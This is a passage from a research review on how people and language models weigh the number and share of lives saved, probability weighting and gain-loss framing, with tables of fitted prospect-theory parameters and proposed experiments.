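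The students compared each camp separately with a road programme and a jobs programme, on a scale from −6 to 6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. Asked directly afterwards where it was better to save lives, 44% of the students chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger and 42% had no preference.

Preferring the small camp could be sensible if scarce water might start a riot in a large camp, or if cholera would soon return there. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of them used it as a reason to help the larger camp.

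In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that purifies enough water to keep about 1,500 ill refugees alive each day. The table leaves out the 17% who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

| What differed | Average benefit (0 to 8) | Would send the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Camp of 11,000 or 250,000 | 6.46 or 4.54 | 93% or 59% |
| Much or little of the water need already met | 5.73 or 5.27 | 77% or 75% |
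| Plane 100% or 60% reliable | 5.67 or 5.33 | 78% or 74% |

The less reliable plane saves 900 people on average instead of 1,500, yet it lowered the ratings by only 0.34. The size of the camp changed them by 1.92, although it made no difference to the number saved. Riots and contagion should be most likely in a large camp with almost no clean water, but the large camp's ratings were just as far behind when it already had 93% of the water it needed.

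In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate both studies. FORRT's atlas entry for *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* gives the overall outcome as mixed and lists three failed replications of the first study. In these, people valued the same rescue more when more people were at risk, the opposite of the original effect. Perhaps they took a larger camp as a sign of greater need.

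However, numbing has appeared in a different task. In *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, Baron (1997) found that people would pay less for government medical insurance against a disease when more patients were incurable, even though the number of curable patients stayed the same.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain numbing by a curve on which each additional death adds less badness than the one before, without any special weight on the share of people saved. If the badness of d deaths is √d, saving 4,500 people removes 24.3 units of badness when 11,000 would otherwise die, but only 4.5 units when 250,000 would. This account differs from the share formula when a rescue saves everyone. Saving all of 10,000 people is worth 100 times as much as saving all of 100 under the share formula, but only ten times as much under the square-root curve.

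### When the larger share costs lives

Choosing to help the smaller camp leads to no extra deaths, because 4,500 people are saved either way. Choices between unequal numbers are a harder test, and the third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues shows how much people's answers depend on the question they are asked.

The researchers asked 165 students how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. The students were told only how many people the disease had killed the year before, and 65% of them required more lives saved for deadlier diseases. The median answers were 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people, 60,000 for one that killed 160,000 and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The implied price of a life therefore fell from about $1,100 to $100.

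Under the share formula, the number of lives needed for a fixed value grows as N^(β/(1+β)), so these medians imply a β of around 4. But the same students then ranked three treatments that would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. More than 60% ranked them by the number saved, which requires a β below 0.21, and only 16% ranked them by share. Since 65% and 60% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the students gave both kinds of answer.

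A single β therefore doesn't describe these people across tasks. The first question didn't include the number of lives saved, so they may have taken the size of the disease as a hint about what a good treatment could achieve. The ranking task gave those numbers side by side.

People who see both options together don't always favour the one that saves the larger number. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) gave 44 students choices such as saving 225 of 300 people from anthrax or 230 of 920. The larger share was favoured in 48% of the responses, although some of the scenarios were about natural resources instead of people.

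The share formula helps explain why this figure is so much higher than the 16%. The table shows the β at which the larger share wins in each choice, including one from Mata's (2016) study in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*.

| Larger share | Larger number | Extra deaths if the share wins | Share wins if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 of 300 | 230 of 920 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 10 | 11 of 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
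| 90 of 100 | 150 of 1,000 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 of 15,000 | 20,000 of 290,000 | 10,000 | 0.31 |

In Bartels's example, the larger number is only 2% higher, so even a slight preference for the larger share is enough to outweigh the difference. In the ranking task, the best treatment saves twice as many people as the one that saves the largest share.

Proportion dominance also weakens when people think more carefully. In a later experiment, Bartels compared students who described themselves as deliberate thinkers with those who said they relied on intuition. On a scale from 0 (strongly favouring the larger number) to 1 (strongly favouring the larger share), the deliberate group averaged 0.34 and the intuitive group 0.52. In another experiment, 49 of 70 students said afterwards that the number should matter more than the share. Those who had leaned towards the share tended to admit that the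 share had influenced them more than it should have.

Mata asked 100 students about cases such as two burning houses, one with 10 people inside and the other with 100. When they could save either all 10 people in the first house or 10 of the 100 in the second, they chose the larger share in 62% of cases. When they could save 11 people in the second house, that figure fell to 35%.

The formula doesn't explain that drop well. Anyone with a β above 0 would choose the small house in the first version, and anyone with a β above 0.04 would choose it in the second. About a quarter of the choices would therefore have to come from people whose β lies between 0 and 0.04. It seems more likely that many people compare the numbers first and use the share only to break ties, which never means saving fewer people.

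The students who still chose the smaller number answered faster. They also did worse in a game where they tried to draw a red ball from a tray. Many people prefer a tray with nine red balls out of 100 to one with a single red ball out of 10, even though their chance of winning is lower. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect. People who make it focus on the number and ignore the share, so finding it in the same students suggests hasty thinking more than a preference for proportions. Baron similarly suggests that people confuse proportions with differences. In a second experiment, he found that participants would pay the same to reduce a risk whether the description gave the percentage or the number of lives saved, although they knew that some of the risks were more common than others.

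### Who belongs in the reference group

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, proposed that people seem to do more for identified victims because those victims make up a larger share of their reference group. Small and Loewenstein (2003) wrote in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that identified victims become their own reference group, so a child trapped in a well is one out of one. Jenni and Loewenstein tested this explanation against three others: vivid details, the certainty of death, and whether the decision comes before or after the accident.

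In their first study, participants considered two road safety programmes. One would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at one interchange, and the other would prevent 25 of the 50,000 yearly traffic deaths in the United States. Of the 86 people who rated each programme separately, 44 rated the interchange programme higher and 13 rated the national one higher. Of the 41 who compared the two directly, 21 chose the interchange programme, three chose the national one and 17 called them equally important. None of the other three explanations received consistent support.

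The two programmes differ in more than their shares, however. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that a plan to fix one interchange may have seemed more effective, more believable or better value for money. Their second study removed most of this ambiguity by describing the same barriers and footbridge at the same Pittsburgh intersection, where two pedestrians died each year. Only the comparison changed:

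| Description of the two deaths | Average priority, relative to each person's other ratings |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 deaths at the intersection | 0.66 |
| 2 of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania | 0.19 |
| 2 of 1,700 in Pennsylvania | −0.25 |

When the share fell from 50% to about 0.1%, the priority rating fell by less than a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The result also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The cleaner test therefore gives weaker evidence. Later studies also failed to find a general preference for identified victims, which leaves less for the theory to explain.

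Still, any difference here is hard to justify, because the programme's consequences are the same however one describes them, as Bartels and Burnett (2011) point out. Jenni and Loewenstein give the similar example of a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population, which one could also describe as killing a tenth of the whole population. Jenni and Loewenstein allow a possible exception for groups that matter in their own right, such as a family or a small community, where losing nearly everyone does a further kind of harm.

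### When the share is good evidence

A share can show how well a treatment works if N counts the people who receive it. Suppose one drug cured 90 of the 100 patients who took it and another cured 150 of 1,000. If a hospital can buy 100 doses of either next year, it should expect the first drug to save 90 people and the second 15. Someone who prefers the first drug is then maximising the number saved. But if N also counts people who never received the drug, a low share may mean only that there were too few doses.

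Completely removing a danger can also have benefits that aren't counted in the number saved, for instance if a few remaining cases could start a new outbreak. In 1993 many people in Milwaukee fell ill from a parasite in the water supply, and the city then spent $89 million, partly so that its treatment would remove 99.999% of the parasites instead of about 99%. Bartels describes this as a small absolute improvement. But the proportion that gets through falls from about 1% to 0.001%, a thousandfold reduction. If illness depends on how many parasites reach the taps, the upgrade could prevent nearly all the cases the old system allowed.

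The same reasoning misleads when the remaining harm is already measured in patients. Raising a treatment's success rate from 80% to 90% halves the failures, while raising it from 10% to 20% reduces them by a ninth. Either change saves 10 more patients in every 100. *Biases in Improvement Decisions* reports 11 studies with 5,342 adults in which people behaved as if they focused on the relative reduction in bad outcomes, and so placed very different values on improvements of the same size.

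### Testing a language model

A limited search found no experiment that varies both the number of lives saved and the number at risk for a language model. Raiyan varied only the number of children in need. If a gift is proportional to its judged value and $5 helps the same number of children in every version, the fall in average gifts between one child and three million would correspond to a β of about 0.02, which would barely tip the anthrax choice. This estimate is very rough because gifts were limited to $5 and the fall could have other causes.

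A direct test would combine three values of S (50, 100 and 200) with three of N (250, 1,000 and 4,000), making nine programmes. The cost, certainty and rating scale stay as in the rescue team experiment, but each prompt adds that everyone the programme doesn't save will die and that there are no later effects. The model rates the programmes with all nine in view, and the experimenter fits

ln(rating) = c + (α + β) ln S − β ln N.

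Because every S appears with every N, the fit can separate diminishing sensitivity to the number saved from the effect of the share saved. If a model's rating is proportional to the number saved alone, it doubles when S doubles and stays the same when N quadruples. If β = 0.5, quadrupling N halves the rating.

Choices could check the result. The experimenter offers 90 of 100 people against a growing number out of 1,000 and notes where the model switches. If α is 1, the switch comes at 90 × 10^(β/(1+β)):

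| β | Number out of 1,000 that matches 90 of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 111 |
| 0.29 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 194 |
| 1 | 285 |

These choices need an "equally good" answer. A model that prefers saving 90 of 100 people to saving 90 of 1,000, but switches when the second option saves 91, is using the share only to break ties. Comparing 100 of 100 with 100 of 101 would show whether a model gives extra weight to saving everyone, since the two shares are almost identical.

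To change the reference group, the experimenter can reuse the example of the hospital with 1,000 patients. In every prompt, 100 of them are on one ward, only this ward will receive the drug, and the drug will cure 90 of the patients there. The last sentence describes the result either as 90 of the ward's 100 patients or as 90 of the hospital's 1,000. Both versions give the same information about the drug's effectiveness, so a model has no reason to rate them differently. But if the wording determines which group the model compares the 90 patients with, a β of 0.29 would make its rating for the ward version nearly twice as high.

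## Estimating value curves and probability weights from risky choices

The rescues in those tests always succeed. When a rescue can fail, a cautious choice may come from how a model values lives, how it treats the probability of success, or both. Researchers usually try to separate the two with prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Researchers have mostly fitted it to language models using gambles for money.

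### The prospect-theory model

Prospect theory treats each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as the money a person has now. A gain of x has the value

v(x) = x^α,

and a loss of x has the value

v(−x) = −λ × x^α.

The exponent α determines how much the curve bends, as in the power curves for lives. The loss-aversion parameter λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Some versions have separate exponents for gains and losses.

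Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1, every probability counts at face value. When γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities count for more than their face value and large ones for less. Above 1, the pattern roughly reverses. A gamble that yields x with probability p, and a smaller gain y otherwise, is worth

u = w(p) × v(x) + [1 − w(p)] × v(y).

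Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so researchers add a logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × [u(A) − u(B)])).

Here κ (kappa) measures how consistently the chooser takes the better option. Choices are nearly random when κ is close to 0, and the chooser takes the better option almost every time when κ is very large.

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) reports the 1992 estimates for people as α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%.

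Suppose a planner treated lives the way these people treated money. The planner can send a rescue team to the flooded village, where it has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people, or send it elsewhere to save 400 for certain. With the bend in the value curve alone, the gamble would be worth as much as saving 455 people for certain. With the probability weight alone, it would be worth 421. In either case, the planner would send the team to the village. With both effects together, the gamble is worth only 374, so the planner saves the 400.

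### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a model is indifferent between surely saving 100 people and a 54% chance of saving 200, with nobody saved otherwise. Then v(100) = w(0.54) × v(200), which simplifies to

w(0.54) = 0.5^α.

If α = 0.88, the right-hand side is 0.54, so the model weights the 54% probability as 0.54 and has slightly diminishing sensitivity to lives. If α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the model values lives in proportion to their number and treats 54% as 50%. A γ of about 0.75 would produce a weight of 0.5. Other values of α also fit, each with a different probability weight.

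Asking the same question about larger rescues doesn't help. A chance p of saving n people is worth a sure rescue of w(p)^(1/α) × n, which is the same share of n whether n is 200 or 200,000. Changing the probability is more useful, as the sure rescues that match each gamble show:

| Chance of saving 200 people | α = 0.88, probabilities at face value | α = 1, γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 31 |
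| 54% | 99 | 100 |
| 90% | 177 | 162 |

This comparison works only if the weighting formula is right. A chooser with the value function √n and the weighting function √p would value every such gamble at p × n lives, so these gambles can't distinguish that chooser from one who maximises the expected number of lives saved.

A better test uses gambles that share the same probability, so that the weight cancels out. The experimenter first finds the number x₁ at which a 50% chance of saving x₁ people, and otherwise nobody, is as good as saving 100 for certain. The experimenter then finds the number x₂ at which a 50% chance of saving x₂ people, and otherwise nobody, is as good as a 50% chance of saving x₁ people, and otherwise 100. The step in value from x₁ to x₂ then equals the step from 100 to x₁, whatever weight the model gives to 50%.

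| Chooser | x₁ | x₂ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in proportion, 50% counts as 25% | 400 | 700 | 300, 300 |
| Square-root value, 50% counts as 50% | 400 | 900 | 300, 500 |

Both choosers give the same first answer, but the experimenter can tell from the second which one has the bent curve. Mild bends are harder to detect because the steps are closer in size. At α = 0.88 with undistorted probabilities, they are 120 and 129, so the experimenter must locate each switch to within a few lives or continue the chain to much larger numbers. Once α is known, the experimenter can calculate the weight of any probability from one match between a sure rescue and a gamble at that probability.

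### Models that never waver

As with the fitted curves for lives, if a model always makes the same choice when a question is repeated, its choices show only how it ranks the options. Many combinations of α and γ can produce the same ranking.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they compared 20 language models with 360 Americans. Their questions with stated probabilities used three pairs of gambles:

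| Option A | Option B | Higher expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B |

Each pair also appeared with losses instead of winnings. The main version of the fitted model treats gains and losses symmetrically, so it predicts the reverse choice for each loss question, and these questions add no information about α or γ.

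GPT-5.1 behaved almost exactly like a maximiser of expected winnings. The main fit gives α = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, while a second version of the formula gives 1.33 and 1.16. Both pairs produce the same choice on each of the six questions, as does α = γ = 1. But an α of 0.87 means each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, while an α of 1.33 means it adds more. The main fit's 95% range for α, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain its own estimate of 0.87, which is another sign that the estimates are unstable.

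The estimates for people also depended on the formula, since α was 0.87 in one version and 0.04 in the other. None of the gambles combined a possible gain with a possible loss, so the choices couldn't separate λ from decisiveness. For GPT-5.1, the second version estimated λ at 1,000, the highest value allowed. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

In another condition, the models saw lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, which made 48 different questions. The estimates of α in the two versions were 1.01 and 1.04 for GPT-5.1, and 0.99 and 1.05 for DeepSeek-R1. Because the questions were more varied, these estimates are better evidence that the two models come close to maximising expected money.

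Choices between options with equal expected gains can also mislead about the shape of a model's value curve. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models such choices, for example between a sure gain of 0.5 and a 50% chance of gaining 1. When OpenAI's models could no longer answer that they were indifferent, they were averse to variance. A model that values gains in proportion to their size, and uses safety only to break ties, would make the same choices as a model with a sharply bent value curve. Slightly raising the gamble's expected gain would distinguish the two, because only the first would switch to the gamble.

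### Estimates for language models

Four other studies estimate these parameters, all using money. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble, and focused on the small model Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. The pairs come from an experiment by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen in Vietnam. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) used 56 gambles with 100 repeats. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) had two small models role-play 400 invented people.

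The table gives both estimates where a study fitted two versions of the formula. All the numbers describe choices about money.

| Chooser | α | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 estimates | 0.88 | 0.61 gains, 0.69 losses | 2.25 |
| People in Vietnam, as given by Wang and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5.1 (Ge and colleagues) | 0.87 or 1.33 | 0.81 or 1.16 | not separable |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ge and colleagues) | 0.89 or 0.92 | 0.80 or 0.83 | not separable |
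| GPT-4.1 (Ge and colleagues) | 0.79 or 0.51 | 2.17 or 1.30 | not separable |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning (Tak and colleagues) | about 1 | nearly undistorted, other formula | about 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Wang and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5 mini (Wang and colleagues) | 0.45 | 2.89 | 4.00 |
| Mistral 7B (Wang and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
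| Qwen2.5 32B (Corazzini and colleagues) | 1.06 gains, 0.93 losses | 1.00 gains, 0.80 losses | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 1.22 gains, 1.12 losses | not reported | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Liu and colleagues) | 1.01 gains, 1.00 losses | not reported | 1.03 |

Two studies tested Qwen2.5 32B and got very different results. Under the estimates by Wang and colleagues, a 50% chance of $200 is worth about $61 for certain, which indicates strong risk aversion. Under those by Corazzini and colleagues, who used a compressed version of the model, the same gamble is worth $104, which indicates a slight taste for risk.

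The instructions may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues told the open models to answer without reasoning, and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values. They wanted the quick, intuitive answers that researchers ask people for in such experiments, but they acknowledge that this may limit the models' abilities.

Their choice rule may matter just as much, because it fixes κ at 1. In their first pair of lotteries, the safe option has an expected value of $19.00 and the risky one $11.30, so a chooser with α = γ = κ = 1 would take the safe option 99.95% of the time. If a model values money in proportion to the amount but answers erratically, the fit can't lower κ to account for the erratic answers, so it has to bend the value curve instead. With α = 0.5, the predicted share of safe choices falls to 78%. Some of the apparent risk aversion in these models may therefore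 be noise.

Prospect theory described some of the models poorly. The table omits Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, which failed both of the study's tests of fit, and Qwen2.5 7B, which passed them but had a λ of 0.01, at the edge of the allowed range. GPT-5 mini also passed, but its γ of 2.89 would make a 10% chance count as about 0.1%, and its λ of 4.00 appears to be the maximum the fit allowed. The model seems more likely to have followed some simple rule than to have had preferences this extreme.

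Corazzini and colleagues' estimates for losses may be unreliable. When they gave Qwen a man's or a woman's name, λ fell from 1.54 to 0.80 in both cases. They conclude that gender made no difference, but adding either name apparently changed Qwen from mildly loss averse to giving losses less weight than gains. The loss exponent was also 0.60 and γ was 0.70 for both names. Such round, matching values suggest that the fitting program may have stopped at a limit or a starting point.

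In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so OLMo's parameters of almost exactly 1 may show only that it used the values it was given. The estimates hardly changed with the invented person the model was choosing for. When asked directly, Llama classified 94.5% of the women but only 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, yet its fitted α was 1.22 for both. A model's description of a person's attitude to risk therefore poorly predicts the choices it makes on their behalf.

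The results for reasoning models are more consistent. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. Without reasoning, models in the study by Tak and colleagues often responded only weakly to expected value. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that the leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those that maximise expected winnings, while the correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. Conversational models also changed their choices when the order of the options changed. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups.

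Even for Qwen3-4B, the separate estimates of α and the probability weights are less certain than its tendency to maximise expected money. The gambles for gains paid nothing when they failed, and the study's more flexible weighting formula allows a curved value function and distorted probabilities to cancel out, as in the square-root example. Straight lines for both are therefore the simplest of several possible explanations for its choices.

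Probability weighting follows different patterns in other tasks. *LLM economicus?* found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not distort probabilities for gains, but that GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do for losses.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) tested each model on gambling games in 56 settings. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models treated likely events as likelier than they were and unlikely events as less likely, more than people did. Some of those models were risk-averse and others were strongly risk-seeking.

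Loss aversion is mostly weaker in models than in people, which agrees with Marks and Vollberg's results. But the estimates depend so much on the questions and the fitting method that no row of the table should be read as a model's fixed attitude to risk.

### Words instead of percentages

Forecasts about people's survival often use words such as "likely" or "possible" instead of percentages. To measure how models interpret such words, Wang and colleagues had them choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a chance described only in words, and looked for the percentage at which the choice switched. GPT-5 mini treated "possible" as a chance of about 4%, while people put it at around 60%. Qwen2.5 32B put "unlikely" at 3%, compared with 25% for people.

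The researchers then replaced the percentages in the lotteries with words, chosen separately for each of the five open models, and refitted the parameters. When both options used words, γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5 14B and fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 32B. The 32B model's λ rose from 1.21 to 1.82, while its α hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the same uncertainty leads to different choices when it is expressed in words instead of percentages. However, the words only loosely matched the percentages they replaced. For Llama 3.1 8B, the words that replaced 10% and 90% correspond to about 26% and 74% on the model's own scale. The new fit accounts for this, but the model still faced different lotteries, and a formula that fits poorly can give different parameters for different lotteries even if the way the model chooses hasn't changed.

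### The lottery tests in *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering* tests how a model handles probability without assuming a formula for the value curve. It first uses the model's choices to fit values for lotteries and their possible outcomes on one scale. It then compares each lottery's fitted value with its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. For "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", the expected utility is halfway between the values of $100 and $0.

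The average difference between a gamble's value and the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the value of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average value of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Across models, the size of this difference had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

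These results suggest that capable models combine probabilities and values fairly consistently, but they don't show that the models maximise the expected number of lives saved. The planner with a square-root curve satisfies the expected-utility rule perfectly, yet values an even chance of saving 1,000 people only as much as saving 250 for certain.

Lotteries could, however, help show whether the logarithmic curves for lives reflect diminishing sensitivity or only noise. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted values for DeepSeek V3.2 were −2.57 for saving one Christian and 2.49 for saving 1,000. If the model follows the expected-utility rule on this scale, an even chance of saving one or 1,000 should have a value of −0.04, the same as surely saving about 32 people on a logarithmic curve. If the model instead values lives in proportion to their number, and the curve bends only because large numbers are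 harder to tell apart, the lottery should be as good as surely saving about 500 people, which has a value of 1.98 on the curve.

A difference of two units would be easy to detect. But *Utility Engineering* reports an average error for each model, and its worked example uses dollars, so the published result doesn't show which prediction holds for lives.

### From money to lives

A limited search found no study that fitted a probability-weighting function to a language model's choices about lives. The search did not cover choices about medical outcomes, where such studies may exist.

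Of the three parameters, γ is the most likely to carry over from money to lives, because a 54% chance is the same probability in a lottery and in a rescue. But the weights can shift with the tone of the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, and its fitted weights became very low even for fairly high probabilities. A prompt about deaths might have some of the same effect without that instruction.

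We have less reason to expect α to carry over from money to lives. The standard method for small money gambles is to calculate the expected value, and training in mathematics probably encourages models to do this. A question about lives may instead lead a model to weigh duties, fairness or the importance of certainty. For lives, even the meaning of λ depends on the wording, since a death can count as a loss or as a missed gain, as in the well-known problem about 600 people facing a disease.

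Tak and colleagues included lives in some of their checks for consistent preferences but fitted no curve to them. In one example, the first option saves one person for certain, and the second has a 25% chance of saving five people and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option always saves more people, so no rising value function combined with prospect-theory weights could favour the first.

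When told to act frightened, Qwen3-4B correctly calculated that the second option saves 3.5 people on average but chose the first. Its written reasoning mentioned a fear of saving nobody, although that outcome was impossible. It chose the second option when told to act angry. One printed example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still give an answer that prospect theory can't describe.

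The two-step test with x₁ and x₂ would measure the curve for lives directly if every option involves the same 10,000 people at risk. A model that treats lives as Qwen3-4B treated dollars when it had no assigned emotion should answer 200 and then 300. A model that doesn't distort probabilities and values lives with the exponent of 0.32 from people's judgments of war deaths would answer about 870 and then 3,100.

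## Lives described as saved or as lost

The two-step test describes each rescue by the number of people it saves. When the number at risk is fixed, the number who die gives the same information. If 200 of 600 people survive, for example, 400 die. A person or model that cares only about how many survive should therefore make the same choice under both descriptions. People often choose differently depending on the description, and so do many language models.

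### The 600-lives problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described by the number of people saved, and another chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
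|---|---|---|---|
| Saved (152 people) | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lost (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Every option saves 200 people on average. Most people chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but most gambled when they were described as deaths. University staff and doctors showed the same reversal.

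Prospect theory explains it by a change of reference point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, so survivors are gains. "Die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so deaths are losses. The 1992 parameters come from choices about money, but they predict the reversal. For lives saved, the value of the gamble relative to the sure option is

w(1/3) × (600/200)^0.88 = 0.336 × 2.63 = 0.88,

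so the sure option wins. For deaths, the badness of the gamble relative to the sure loss is

w(2/3) × (600/400)^0.88 = 0.564 × 1.43 = 0.81,

so the gamble wins. The loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies both losses and cancels out.

The two halves of the reversal have different causes. When lives are described as saved, a 1/3 chance is weighted at almost exactly 1/3, so the preference comes entirely from the bend in the value curve. When they are described as lost, the bend alone would make the gamble 95% as bad as the sure loss, and most of the difference between the two options comes from giving a 2/3 chance too little weight.

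Certainty also mattered in another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions about an epidemic. Most people preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble loses 80 lives on average. When both probabilities were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The 1992 parameters predict both answers. But most people again preferred to risk losing 100 lives when they read that lives were in danger only if the disease carried a particular virus, which had a probability of 10%. The overall chances were still 10% and 8%, so here too the description changed the choice.

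### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The two wordings are equivalent only if the numbers are exact. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". Suppose a reader expects 250 people to survive under the first description and 150 under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average either way, so someone who values lives in proportion to their number should choose the sure option under the first description and the gamble under the second.

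Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. After participants made their choice, he asked them how they had understood the numbers. The usual reversal appeared among those who had read the numbers as minimums but not among those who had read them as exact. This supports the argument, but participants may have settled on the reading that best justified the choice they had just made.

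Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a more direct test, and Mandel predicted that it would remove the effect. When Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published experiments, repeated the comparison with "exactly" in the text, people still reversed their choices. The "at least" reading may explain some people's answers, but not the whole effect.

### Models in new stories

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Kenneth Payne looked for the same pattern in 2,550 decisions by GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without its reasoning mode). The stories were new, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each story offered a choice between 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. The points stood for things such as territory, market share or a lead in a game, but never for lives.

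| Story | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The models followed the human pattern in the first three stories, showed little effect in the next two, and reversed the pattern in the last. When they read the border dispute in French, the difference between its two versions fell from 42 percentage points to 15.

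Payne concludes that a story's language determines how a model treats risk, but some versions differ in more than wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, while in the loss version the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. A trailing coach has a reason to attack that a coach in a tied game lacks. In the loss version of the career story, layoffs are spreading through the industry, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job.

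The effect vanished when GPT-4o and o3 saw the options as bare formulas. They called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. But the prompt also defined the value of an outcome as the change in points, which amounts to an instruction to be risk-neutral. The models followed that instruction, so their answers don't show how they would value the outcomes without it.

Reasoning did not consistently protect models against the effect of wording in the stories. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss wording, and that people were less sensitive than conversational models. This seems to conflict with the story results, but their test changed the outcome rather than its description, replacing a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100. A model gets the highest consistency score if its choices flip between the two versions. A model that always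 takes the safe option with gains and gambles with losses can therefore score perfectly, even though this pattern is behind the 600-lives effect.

### Six models and an outbreak

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, came closer to the original problem. They collected 11,519 choices from six models answering without a reasoning mode. One of their four stories is about an outbreak that threatens the lives of 600 people. The others concern a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment and 600 hectares of forest. In all four, the safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing.

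Each model got every story in both wordings. Seven cards gave details such as the cost, timing and worst case of each option, and the model could open at most zero, two, three or four of them before choosing, depending on the run. The table gives the wording gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. The last two columns combine the runs with two, three and four cards.

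| Model | All stories, no cards | Outbreak, with cards | Average of other stories, with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 49 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 53 | 54 |

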